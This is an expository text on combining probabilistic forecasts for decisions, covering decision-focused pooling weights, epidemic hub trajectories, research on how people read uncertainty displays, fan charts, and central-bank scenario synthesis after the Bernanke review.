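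The second test was on 5,000 monthly series of demand for Royal Air Force spare parts, with only six months for choosing the weights and six for testing them. At a shortage cost of 19, the score-minimising weights led to a cost of 132.5 and equal weights to 132.7, while the weights chosen to minimise the cost led to 135.9. A shortage cost of 19 means that demand should exceed the order only one month in twenty, so six months give very little information about whether the weights produce the right order. The score uses the whole distribution, so each month provides more information. At a shortage cost of 4, where shortages are more common, the cost-minimising weights did better, with 32.2 against 36.2.

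### Learning the weights from the decision

In the Walmart study, the decision only required reading off a quantile. Stratigakos, Pineda and Morales (2025), in *Decision-focused linear pooling for probabilistic forecast combination*, extended the idea to decisions that require solving an optimisation problem. Each set of weights gives a pooled distribution, and we can calculate the cost of the best plan under that distribution once the outcome is known. They search for the weights that lead to the lowest cost, so one optimisation problem sits inside another.

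There are two ways to set the weights. One method calculates how a small change in the weights would change the plan and its cost, then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the cost. Neural networks are trained the same way, and here the planning problem is one of the network's layers. A simpler method bases each forecaster's weight on how well their forecasts have performed.

In tests on trading solar power in an electricity market and scheduling a power grid with uncertain wind, the method led to lower expected costs than well-established ways of combining forecasts. Weights with a better statistical score didn't always lead to better decisions. Minimising a mixture of the cost and a score consistently improved both the decisions and the quality of the forecast, which agrees with the Walmart results. The score probably helps because it stops the weights from fitting chance patterns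 in past costs.

Tallman and West (2022), in *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis*, bring the decision into the combined distribution itself. They start from a weighted pool of models, with weights $\pi_j$ that can reflect past performance. They add a deliberately wide distribution as a fallback in case all the models are poor. Each model has its own best decision, $x_j$, and $s_j(y,x_j)$ is how well that decision would turn out if the outcome were $y$. The combined density is

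$$f(y)\propto\sum_j\pi_j\,e^{\tau s_j(y,x_j)}\,p_j(y),$$

where $p_j$ is model $j$'s density. If $\tau$ is zero, this is the ordinary pool. A positive $\tau$ gives more weight to models whose decisions should do well. The user chooses a target for the expected result, slightly above what the ordinary pool promises. The value of $\tau$ follows from that target, and the resulting density has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ordinary pool among all those that reach the target.

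The formula also raises the probability of the outcomes in which those decisions succeed. A shop that used it would shift its demand forecast towards weeks when its orders worked out well. Tallman and West acknowledge that the result is not a traditional predictive distribution. They recommend small targets and rely on the starting weights to limit the influence of models that predict unrealistically good results.

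They illustrate the method with a simplified central bank, which sets an interest rate to bring inflation to a target without moving the rate far from its current level. They simulated ten past observations and fitted three regression models, one of which had exactly the right variables. Bayesian model averaging put about 95% of its weight on that model and gave a rate of 1.09, with a loss of 1.21. Equal weights gave 1.06, with a loss of 0.58. Their method gave 1.02, with a loss of 0.47, where the best possible rate would have lost about 0.4. Model averaging did badly despite favoring the right model because ten observations were too few to estimate that model well. These results come from a single simulated data set, so they are little evidence that the method usually does better.

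Their other example is a daily portfolio of 13 currencies and market indices, from January 2009 to March 2010. The portfolio earned more than one based on Bayesian model averaging, with a better ratio of return to risk. A version that weighted the models only by the results of past decisions based on them did worse than Bayesian model averaging. Much of the gain came from a bet against the euro in late 2009, as the debt crisis developed. Fifteen months with one especially profitable bet can't establish that the method would do better in general.

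### One user or many

When a combination serves one user whose costs are known and stable, it makes sense to take those costs into account. This becomes a problem when others use the same forecast. In the earlier example, two forecasters both know that mean demand is 100, but one states a standard deviation of 5 and the other 15, when the true value is 10. For three ways of weighting them in a linear pool, the table gives the expected CRPS and how much more each user would pay than with a perfect forecast. The shop has a critical ratio of 0.9. The other user is a hospital pharmacy with a ratio of 0.99, because a unit short costs it 99 times as much as a unit left over.

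| Weight on the narrow forecast | Expected CRPS | Extra cost for the shop | Extra cost for the pharmacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.43 (best CRPS) | 5.67 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.50 (best for the shop) | 5.68 | none | 17% |
| 0.83 (best for the pharmacy) | 5.88 | 15% | none |

The weights with the best CRPS suit the shop almost perfectly, because its quantile falls where the pool is nearly right. They are expensive for the pharmacy, because the pool's far tail comes entirely from the forecaster who overstates the uncertainty. The weights that suit the pharmacy give it the right 0.99 quantile but make most of the distribution too narrow, so the shop would order too little if it used them.

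A forecaster who publishes for many unknown users should therefore choose weights with a general score and separately check how the forecast does in the tails. Gerding and colleagues similarly suggest that forecasting hubs could keep their usual scores and add some based on particular public health decisions. They also point out that some uses, such as keeping the public informed about an outbreak, may have no loss function that anyone could write down. Only a general score is available in such cases.

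Replacing general scores entirely with a decision-based one would be risky, even if the hub announced it in advance. Under the allocation score, a team could work out its preferred split of the supply and submit each state's share as its median for that state. The medians would add up to the supply, so the score would use exactly that split. This would not be dishonest under the score's rules, but it could badly mislead a hospital that took the published median as the middle of the range of likely admissions.

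To check whether tailoring would matter, the shop can calculate what each candidate combination would have cost it in past weeks and compare that ranking with the ranking by CRPS. If one combination is cheapest at every critical ratio from, say, 0.5 to 0.99, the choice doesn't depend on the exact costs. If the rankings differ, the shop needs enough weeks of data to tell whether the difference is real. At a ratio of 0.9, that means at least a few years, because only one week in ten should end in a shortage.

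With a shorter record, minimising a mixture of cost and score is safer than minimising cost alone. The shop can also leave the published combination unchanged and correct only its own order. If demand has exceeded the pool's 0.9 quantile in only 4% of past weeks, the shop can order a lower quantile of the same pool. The pharmacy can make its own correction too, and neither changes the forecast the other uses.

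## Presenting a combined distribution to decision-makers

The shop and the pharmacy can each correct their own order only if both receive the full pooled distribution. A forecaster who publishes only one summary of it limits what users can do with the forecast. The table shows the equally weighted pool of A and B in the forms forecasters commonly use.

| Form | What the shop sees | What the shop can't work out |
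| --- | --- | --- |
| Point forecast | 110 | How likely any other value is |
| 90% interval | 87.2 to 126.5 | That demand near 108 is less likely than demand near 120 |
| Chance of crossing a threshold | 57% chance of demand above 110 | The chance of crossing any other threshold |
| Full density | A curve with peaks near 100 and 120 | Whether busy weeks tend to come in runs |
| Fan chart | Shaded bands for each of the coming weeks | The same, and the shape inside each band |
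| Trajectories | A few hundred simulated sequences of weekly demand | How likely very rare outcomes are |
| Scenarios | About 100 if a rival shop reopens, about 120 if it doesn't | How likely the rival is to reopen |

A short summary can be all a user needs. If the shop is only deciding whether to book a second van in case demand exceeds 110, the 57% is enough. But the shop can't use the 57% to choose how much to order, and the interval is only a rough guide to that. If the shop assumes the interval comes from a normal distribution, it puts the 0.9 quantile at about 122, whereas the pool's 0.9 quantile is 124.3.

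### What hubs lose by collecting quantiles

A separate density for each week doesn't show how the weeks are related. Suppose B forecasts a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5 for each of the next two weeks, and the shop wants to stock for both at once. Adding the two 0.9 quantiles gives 252.8, which is the 0.9 quantile of the total only if the forecast errors in the two weeks are always equal. If the errors are independent, the 0.9 quantile of the total is 249.1. The chance that at least one week exceeds its own 0.9 quantile, 126.4, is 10% in the first case and 19% in the second.

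Quantiles calculated separately for each week can hide an epidemic's peak. If ten simulated epidemics each reach 100 cases in a different week and stay at 10 in all the others, at least nine of them have 10 cases in any given week. The median and the 0.8 quantile are therefore flat at 10, even though every simulated epidemic peaks at 100.

The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub switched from collecting quantiles to collecting simulated trajectories in mid-2022. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, used the July 2022 round to see what the old format would have lost. Teams had projected weekly cases and deaths for up to a year under four scenarios, combining two booster campaigns with two assumptions about vaccine effectiveness. Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain together had five targets with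 three models each, and nearly every model supplied 100 trajectories per scenario. The researchers also reduced the resulting 5,920 trajectories to 23 quantiles per week.

From the trajectories they could estimate the size and timing of peaks and the total over the year, none of which they could meaningfully get from the weekly quantiles. For example, 10% of the trajectories had a higher total than the year before. (This 10% isn't a forecast probability. The four scenarios count equally in it, and nobody had said that they were equally likely.)

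They also compared three ensembles: all the trajectories together, a linear pool rebuilt from each model's quantiles, and the median of the models' quantiles. The ensembles had similar centres but different upper tails. In Spain, the upper end of the 98% interval for weekly cases averaged 1,016 per 100,000 people in the ensemble of trajectories and 173 in the median of quantiles.

This sixfold gap comes from taking the median, not from the quantile format. The linear pool used the same quantiles and came out nearly identical to the ensemble of trajectories. With three models, the median at each quantile level is the middle model's value, so a large winter wave that only one model projects disappears. The US hub chose the median for its robustness, but here it removed a minority projection that a hospital planner might have wanted to see.

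Trajectories can also be reweighted after publication. Sherratt and colleagues weighted each one in inverse proportion to its average error so far and updated the weights as new data arrived. This often narrowed the ensemble, because trajectories with a winter wave that never came lost weight. But the forecasts hardly improved, with a typical WIS 0.99 times that of the unweighted ensemble. The ratio fell to 0.77 when the weights used all 31 weeks of data, but by then few or no new observations were left to test the forecasts on.

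Collecting trajectories has drawbacks. Some methods, such as quantile regression, produce quantiles directly, without trajectories. With 100 trajectories, the top 1% of a model's distribution depends on a single run, so a team that could summarise thousands of runs would estimate the tail more precisely by submitting quantiles. Trajectories are also unnecessary when a hub knows in advance which quantity users will ask about, because it can request quantiles of that quantity. The study of reopening policies could report the chance of exceeding hospital capacity because its organisers had asked each group for the distribution of the peak itself.

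### Do people decide better with probabilities?

So far this assumes that users can work with whatever they receive. Psychologists have tested that, mostly with weather forecasts.

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company, who on each simulated night could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if they froze. Some participants saw only the forecast low temperature, some also saw an estimate of its uncertainty, and some got advice on whether to salt, similar to an official warning. Over three experiments, people who saw the uncertainty estimate more often salted when they should have and saved the money when they could than people who saw only the temperature. The estimate also increased their trust in the forecast. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature grew reluctant to salt, and the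 uncertainty estimate weakened this effect. In a 2015 follow-up, LeClerc and Joslyn found that adding a probability to the advice improved both compliance and decisions, while slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference.

Michael Fernandes and colleagues (2018) measured the gain in a different task, which paid people according to how well they timed their walk to a bus stop. The best display showed the distribution of arrival times as 50 dots, each representing a 2% chance. People who used it earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted arrival time, and made more consistent decisions. A plot of the CDF did nearly as well. Stating a probability in words and numbers did less well, and the results varied with the probability stated.

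The closest experiment to the shop's problem had a less encouraging result. Paul Goodwin, Dilek Önkal and Mary Thomson (2010) asked people to set production levels for a series of products. Either producing too little cost twice as much per unit as producing too much, or the reverse. Everyone saw a point forecast, and some also saw a 50% or a 95% prediction interval. The intervals did not improve decisions, and they made people less likely to adjust production to avoid the more expensive error.

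One plausible reason is that the intervals didn't show the quantile these people needed. With those costs the critical ratio is 2/3 or 1/3, but a 50% interval ends at the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, and a 95% interval ends further out. Participants therefore had to interpolate in their heads, whereas the bus passengers could count dots. If that is the explanation, a forecaster who knows that the shop's critical ratio is 0.9 should give it an 80% interval and point out that the upper end is the amount to order.

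These gains are modest, and they come from artificial tasks with forecasts that the experimenters had made reliable. They are weak evidence about trained staff, or about firms where software turns the distribution into an order without anyone looking at a chart. Still, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research on probabilities in weather forecasts and concluded that ordinary people can use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully.

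Probabilities need careful presentation because some misreadings are common. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. The right answer is that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast, and a majority chose it only in New York. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, more people thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area.

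Intervals cause a similar confusion. In experiments by Sonia Savelli and Joslyn (2013), about a third of the people who saw a drawing of a temperature interval read its ends as the day's high and the night's low, even with a key beside it. Joslyn and Savelli later named this the deterministic construal error. People don't realise that the picture shows uncertainty, so they look for a definite quantity it could depict. Most experiments would miss the error because they tell participants at the start that the display shows uncertainty.

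Trajectories can also mislead people, as hurricane maps show. The usual map shows a cone around the likely path, and many people think the widening cone means that the storm will grow. Lace Padilla and colleagues (2017) found that drawing a set of possible paths reduced this mistake, but people then expected more damage at a place if one of the lines happened to run through it, though the lines were only a sample.

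Readers can also misunderstand probabilities expressed in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90%, but David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people reading its sentences typically took the phrase to mean a much lower probability.

### How a fan chart works

Central banks have had to choose among these forms in public. According to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026), the Bank of England was the first to publish its view of risk as a distribution, and other institutions widely imitated its fan charts. Hall and Mitchell later combined the densities from the Bank's fan charts with those of the National Institute.

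For each future quarter, the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee had to settle three numbers: the most likely value of inflation, how uncertain it was, and whether the risks were greater on one side. Past forecast errors gave a starting point for the uncertainty, which the committee could then raise or lower. The three numbers define a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one normal curve to the right half of another. If the most likely value is $\mu$ and the two halves have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the density is

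$$f(y)=\frac{2}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

with $\sigma_1$ for values below $\mu$ and $\sigma_2$ for values above it. The probability below $\mu$ is $\sigma_1/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$.

Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with $\sigma_1=0.8$ and $\sigma_2=1.2$. Inflation then has a 60% chance of being above 2%, and its mean is 2.3%. In the Bank's more recent charts, the darkest band holds 30% of the probability, and each of the two pairs of lighter bands holds another 30%. Here the darkest band would run from 1.7% to 2.5%. The next pair would widen the range to 1.3% to 3.0%, and the last pair to 0.7% to 4.0%. Repeating this for every quarter and joining the bands gives the fan.

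Even readers who know the bands show uncertainty can easily misread them. A reader who wants the chance of inflation above 3% might reason that 40% of the probability lies outside the first three bands, so half of that, 20%, lies above 3%. The correct answer is 24%, because each band has the same density at its lower and upper edges, which leaves more probability above the bands than below. Like any set of weekly or quarterly quantiles, the fan also cannot be used to calculate the chance that inflation stays above 3% for a whole year.

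### The Bernanke review

In July 2023, after inflation had risen far above the Bank of England's forecasts, its governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review how the Bank made and used its forecasts. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) made 12 recommendations, many of them about outdated software and models.

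MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* quotes Bernanke's view that the Bank of England's fan charts "have weak conceptual foundations", that the public pays them little attention, and that "they should be eliminated". He also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast, which assumed that interest rates would follow the path markets expected, even when the committee had a different path in mind. In place of the fan charts, he recommended publishing alternative scenarios alongside the forecast. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* reports his reasoning that scenarios would help the public understand why the committee had chosen a policy and how well that policy would hold up if the economy behaved differently. He stopped short of recommending that the Bank publish its own path for interest rates.

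The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. According to Adrian and colleagues, it began publishing explicit scenarios in November 2025. In its April 2026 report, after a conflict in the Middle East had disrupted energy supplies, it replaced the baseline with three scenarios.

The Bank still publishes the fan charts in its public data files, but now calculates them only from past forecast errors, with no judgment about current risks. This makes them a version of the error-quantile method, and they share its main weakness because a new shock can't widen the distribution until the resulting errors enter the record. The April 2026 report was published after such a shock, before the record reflected it.

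Other central banks have moved the same way. Adrian and colleagues cite a survey of 25 central banks in which about a quarter used scenario analysis before the pandemic and about 45% did in 2025. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada gave its outlook only as two scenarios, without probabilities. Sweden's Riksbank has published scenarios regularly since 2023 and gives an interest-rate path for each.

Bernanke's criticisms are partly about the fan chart. Few people look at fan charts, which is a reason to stop featuring them but not a reason to stop calculating a distribution. It is also unclear whether the public understands scenarios any better. Adrian and colleagues quote a 2025 review for the Federal Reserve that found no clear best practice for communicating uncertainty to the public.

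### What scenarios leave out

A scenario explains how something could happen, such as how a fall in house prices could make banks cut lending and so affect output and inflation. Unlike a quantile, it lets a committee debate each step.

Scenarios can also roughly represent a distribution. The European Central Bank (ECB) notes that one upside and one downside scenario with equal probabilities can represent a symmetric forecast, and that more complicated distributions need more scenarios. In the shop's case, demand of 115 or 125 with equal probability has the same mean and standard deviation as B's forecast. With these scenarios, the shop would order 125, close to the correct order of 126.4. The pharmacy, with its critical ratio of 0.99, would also order 125, but it should order 131.6.

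Most central banks don't publish probabilities for their scenarios, but a policymaker needs them to decide, by the cost-loss rule, whether to prepare for a severe recession. The choice of scenarios is also informal. Staff add and drop them from one meeting to the next, often without recording why, so it is hard to tell whether the risks have changed or only the staff's interests.

A probability distribution can show how likely weak growth is without showing what might cause it. At the Federal Reserve, the staff's briefing for the policy committee, now known as the Tealbook, has contained scenarios since the mid-1990s and a statistical distribution for growth since 2017. In the December 2018 edition, both appeared in the same chapter with nothing to connect them. One exhibit described a recession that began in financial markets, and the other estimated the chance of weak growth. Neither gave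 the probability of that recession.

### Scenario synthesis

Adrian and colleagues propose a way to connect the two, which they call scenario synthesis. It is a linear pool, but the components and the method of choosing the weights are unusual. The steps are:

1. Treat the baseline and each scenario as a conditional density $p_j(y)$, the distribution of the outcome if a stated set of assumptions holds and a stated model is right. If staff published only a number for a scenario, move the baseline's density so that it centres on that number.
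2. Choose a reference density $p(y)$ that aims to cover every possibility, for example a survey's pooled distribution or a statistical model that uses financial conditions.
3. Combine the scenarios in a linear pool, $f(y)=\sum_j w_jp_j(y)$.
4. Choose the weights that make $f$ as similar as possible to $p$, and report how much of a gap remains.

For step 4 they measure similarity by

$$\int\frac{f(y)\,p(y)}{f(y)+p(y)}\,dy.$$

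Suppose someone draws a value from $p$, and a statistician who thinks $f$ and $p$ equally likely sources tries to tell which it came from. The fraction $f/(f+p)$ is the probability the statistician gives to the wrong source, and the integral is the average of that probability over draws from $p$. The integral is 0.5 if the two densities are identical, because the statistician can't tell them apart, and 0 if they don't overlap. A small penalty prevents weights of exactly zero, and no scenario may get more weight than the baseline.

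The method borrows from Bayesian predictive synthesis, but it sets the weights by matching one forecast to a reference forecast instead of using past outcomes, so the result can be no better than the reference. A planner who only needs a quantile should take it directly from the reference. The synthesis adds explanations for the reference's risks and a warning when the scenarios don't cover them. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, calls this warning a "red flag".

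### December 2007 and December 2018

They tried the method on the Federal Reserve staff's scenarios for 2008 growth, written in December 2007, the month the recession began. They used two distributions from the time for the reference. Economists at the New York Fed, who were in daily contact with financial markets, had given a 25% chance of negative growth, after conversion to the staff's measure. The pooled Survey of Professional Forecasters gave 7%.

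| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight, New York Fed reference | Weight, survey reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1.3% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Market-based interest rate | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

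The best pool still matched the New York Fed's distribution poorly. It scored 69% on a measure of overlap where 100% is perfect, up from 58% for the baseline alone. The pool lacked the lower tail. Even the credit crunch scenario had output falling by only 0.4%, while the actual fall over 2008 was more than 2%. All the scenarios came from the same model, which had no bank runs or fire sales. The method is useful because staff who ran it that month would have learned that their worst scenario was too mild for the risks their New York colleagues saw.

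Adrian and colleagues warn against reading the table's 0.24 weight on a credit crunch as a 24% chance that one will happen. They left out an eighth path, with stronger exports, because it had the same growth projection as "more room to grow". Either would have fitted equally well, so a weight such as 0.24 can't be the probability that one particular story comes true. The housing scenario gets almost no weight, though housing was at the centre of the crisis, because its growth projection was too close to the baseline's to improve the fit.

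The rule that no scenario can have more weight than the baseline reflects the baseline's status within the institution, but it worsens the fit. Three scenarios under the New York Fed reference and two under the survey have the same weight as the baseline, so the rule, not the data, kept their weights from rising further. Against the survey, "more room to grow" alone had an overlap of 83%, compared with 75% for the full synthesis.

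The weights are true probabilities in one special case, when all the densities and the reference come from the same model and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. The shop would fit this case if A's forecast is right when the rival reopens and B's is right when it doesn't. If the chance of reopening is 30%, the overall distribution is the linear pool with weights of 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B, and a synthesis without the extra rules that matched this pool would recover the 30%.

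In the calmer conditions of December 2018, the synthesis overlapped by 96% with its reference, the New York Fed's statistical model. The weights were 0.48 for the baseline, 0.15 for stronger supply, 0.30 for two mild slowdowns together and 0.07 for a recession that starts in financial markets. But with the Tealbook's own distribution as the reference, the baseline's weight was 0.87 and the recession's was close to zero. When the researchers used the New York reference again but matched inflation as well as growth, the weight on a foreign slowdown rose from 0.17 to 0.38. It rose because that scenario had low inflation, as the reference did, and not because anyone had changed their mind about foreign economies. Adrian and colleagues recommend reporting the weights under each plausible reference, so that users can see how much they change.

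The Banque de France has applied the method to the euro area's June 2025 projections, and a Bank of England team has applied it to the three scenarios of April 2026. The team found that at the three-year horizon the scenarios captured about 87% of the inflation risk in a survey of firms. For the Bank's interest rate a year ahead, they covered only about the middle half of the distribution implied by market prices. The ECB published a blog post on the approach, *Looking beyond the baseline*, on 24 November 2026 (Zimic, 2026).

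Another solution is to use one model to produce both the scenarios and their probabilities. In Schröder's (2026) model, presented in *Multivariate uncertainty and distributional transmission*, the economy moves between states, and a shock can change the chance of entering each one. He applied the geopolitical shock of January 2022, just before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, to the economy of that month and to that of December 2025. The shock raised stagflation risk less when applied to the December 2025 economy. With this approach, the probabilities belong to the scenarios, but they depend on a single model being roughly right.

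Even with good probabilities, a planner can't simply average the plans that suit each scenario. If A's and B's forecasts are equally likely to be right, the shop's best order is the pool's 0.9 quantile, 124.3, while the average of its orders under the two forecasts is 119.6. Central banks must also account for how the policy they choose changes the risks they are planning for.

### When no distribution seems credible

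The main objection to publishing a distribution is that a precise number can hide how little anyone knows. An estimate such as a 24% chance of inflation above 3% depends on a model, and in a new situation people may not trust any model. The Bank of Canada made a version of this argument in April 2025, when it said that uncertainty about US trade policy would make any baseline spuriously precise. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve's staff suspended one of their statistical risk exhibits because they judged its distributions unreliable. Economists use the term deep uncertainty for situations where people can't agree on the model or on the probabilities to put into it.

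The objection justifies dropping the decimal places, but it is a less convincing reason to give no probabilities. A firm that reads two scenarios without probabilities still has to decide whether to prepare for the worse one, and its decision implies a judgment about whether the chance of that scenario is above the firm's cost-loss ratio. The central bank's staff are probably better placed than the firm to judge that chance.

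Forecasters could give a range of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster will say only that the chance of demand above 110 is between 30% and 60%. A second van would avoid a loss of 300 if demand exceeds 110, so the shop should book it if it costs less than 90 and shouldn't if it costs more than 180. The forecaster's vagueness matters only at prices in between, where the shop at least knows that the forecast is too imprecise to show whether booking is worthwhile.

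A range of probabilities also has the advantage that outcomes can show it to be wrong. If events that a bank gives a 10% to 20% chance keep happening half the time, anyone can see the error from the record. No outcome can contradict a scenario without a probability, even if it was the wrong thing to worry about, so the staff who wrote it have no errors to learn from.
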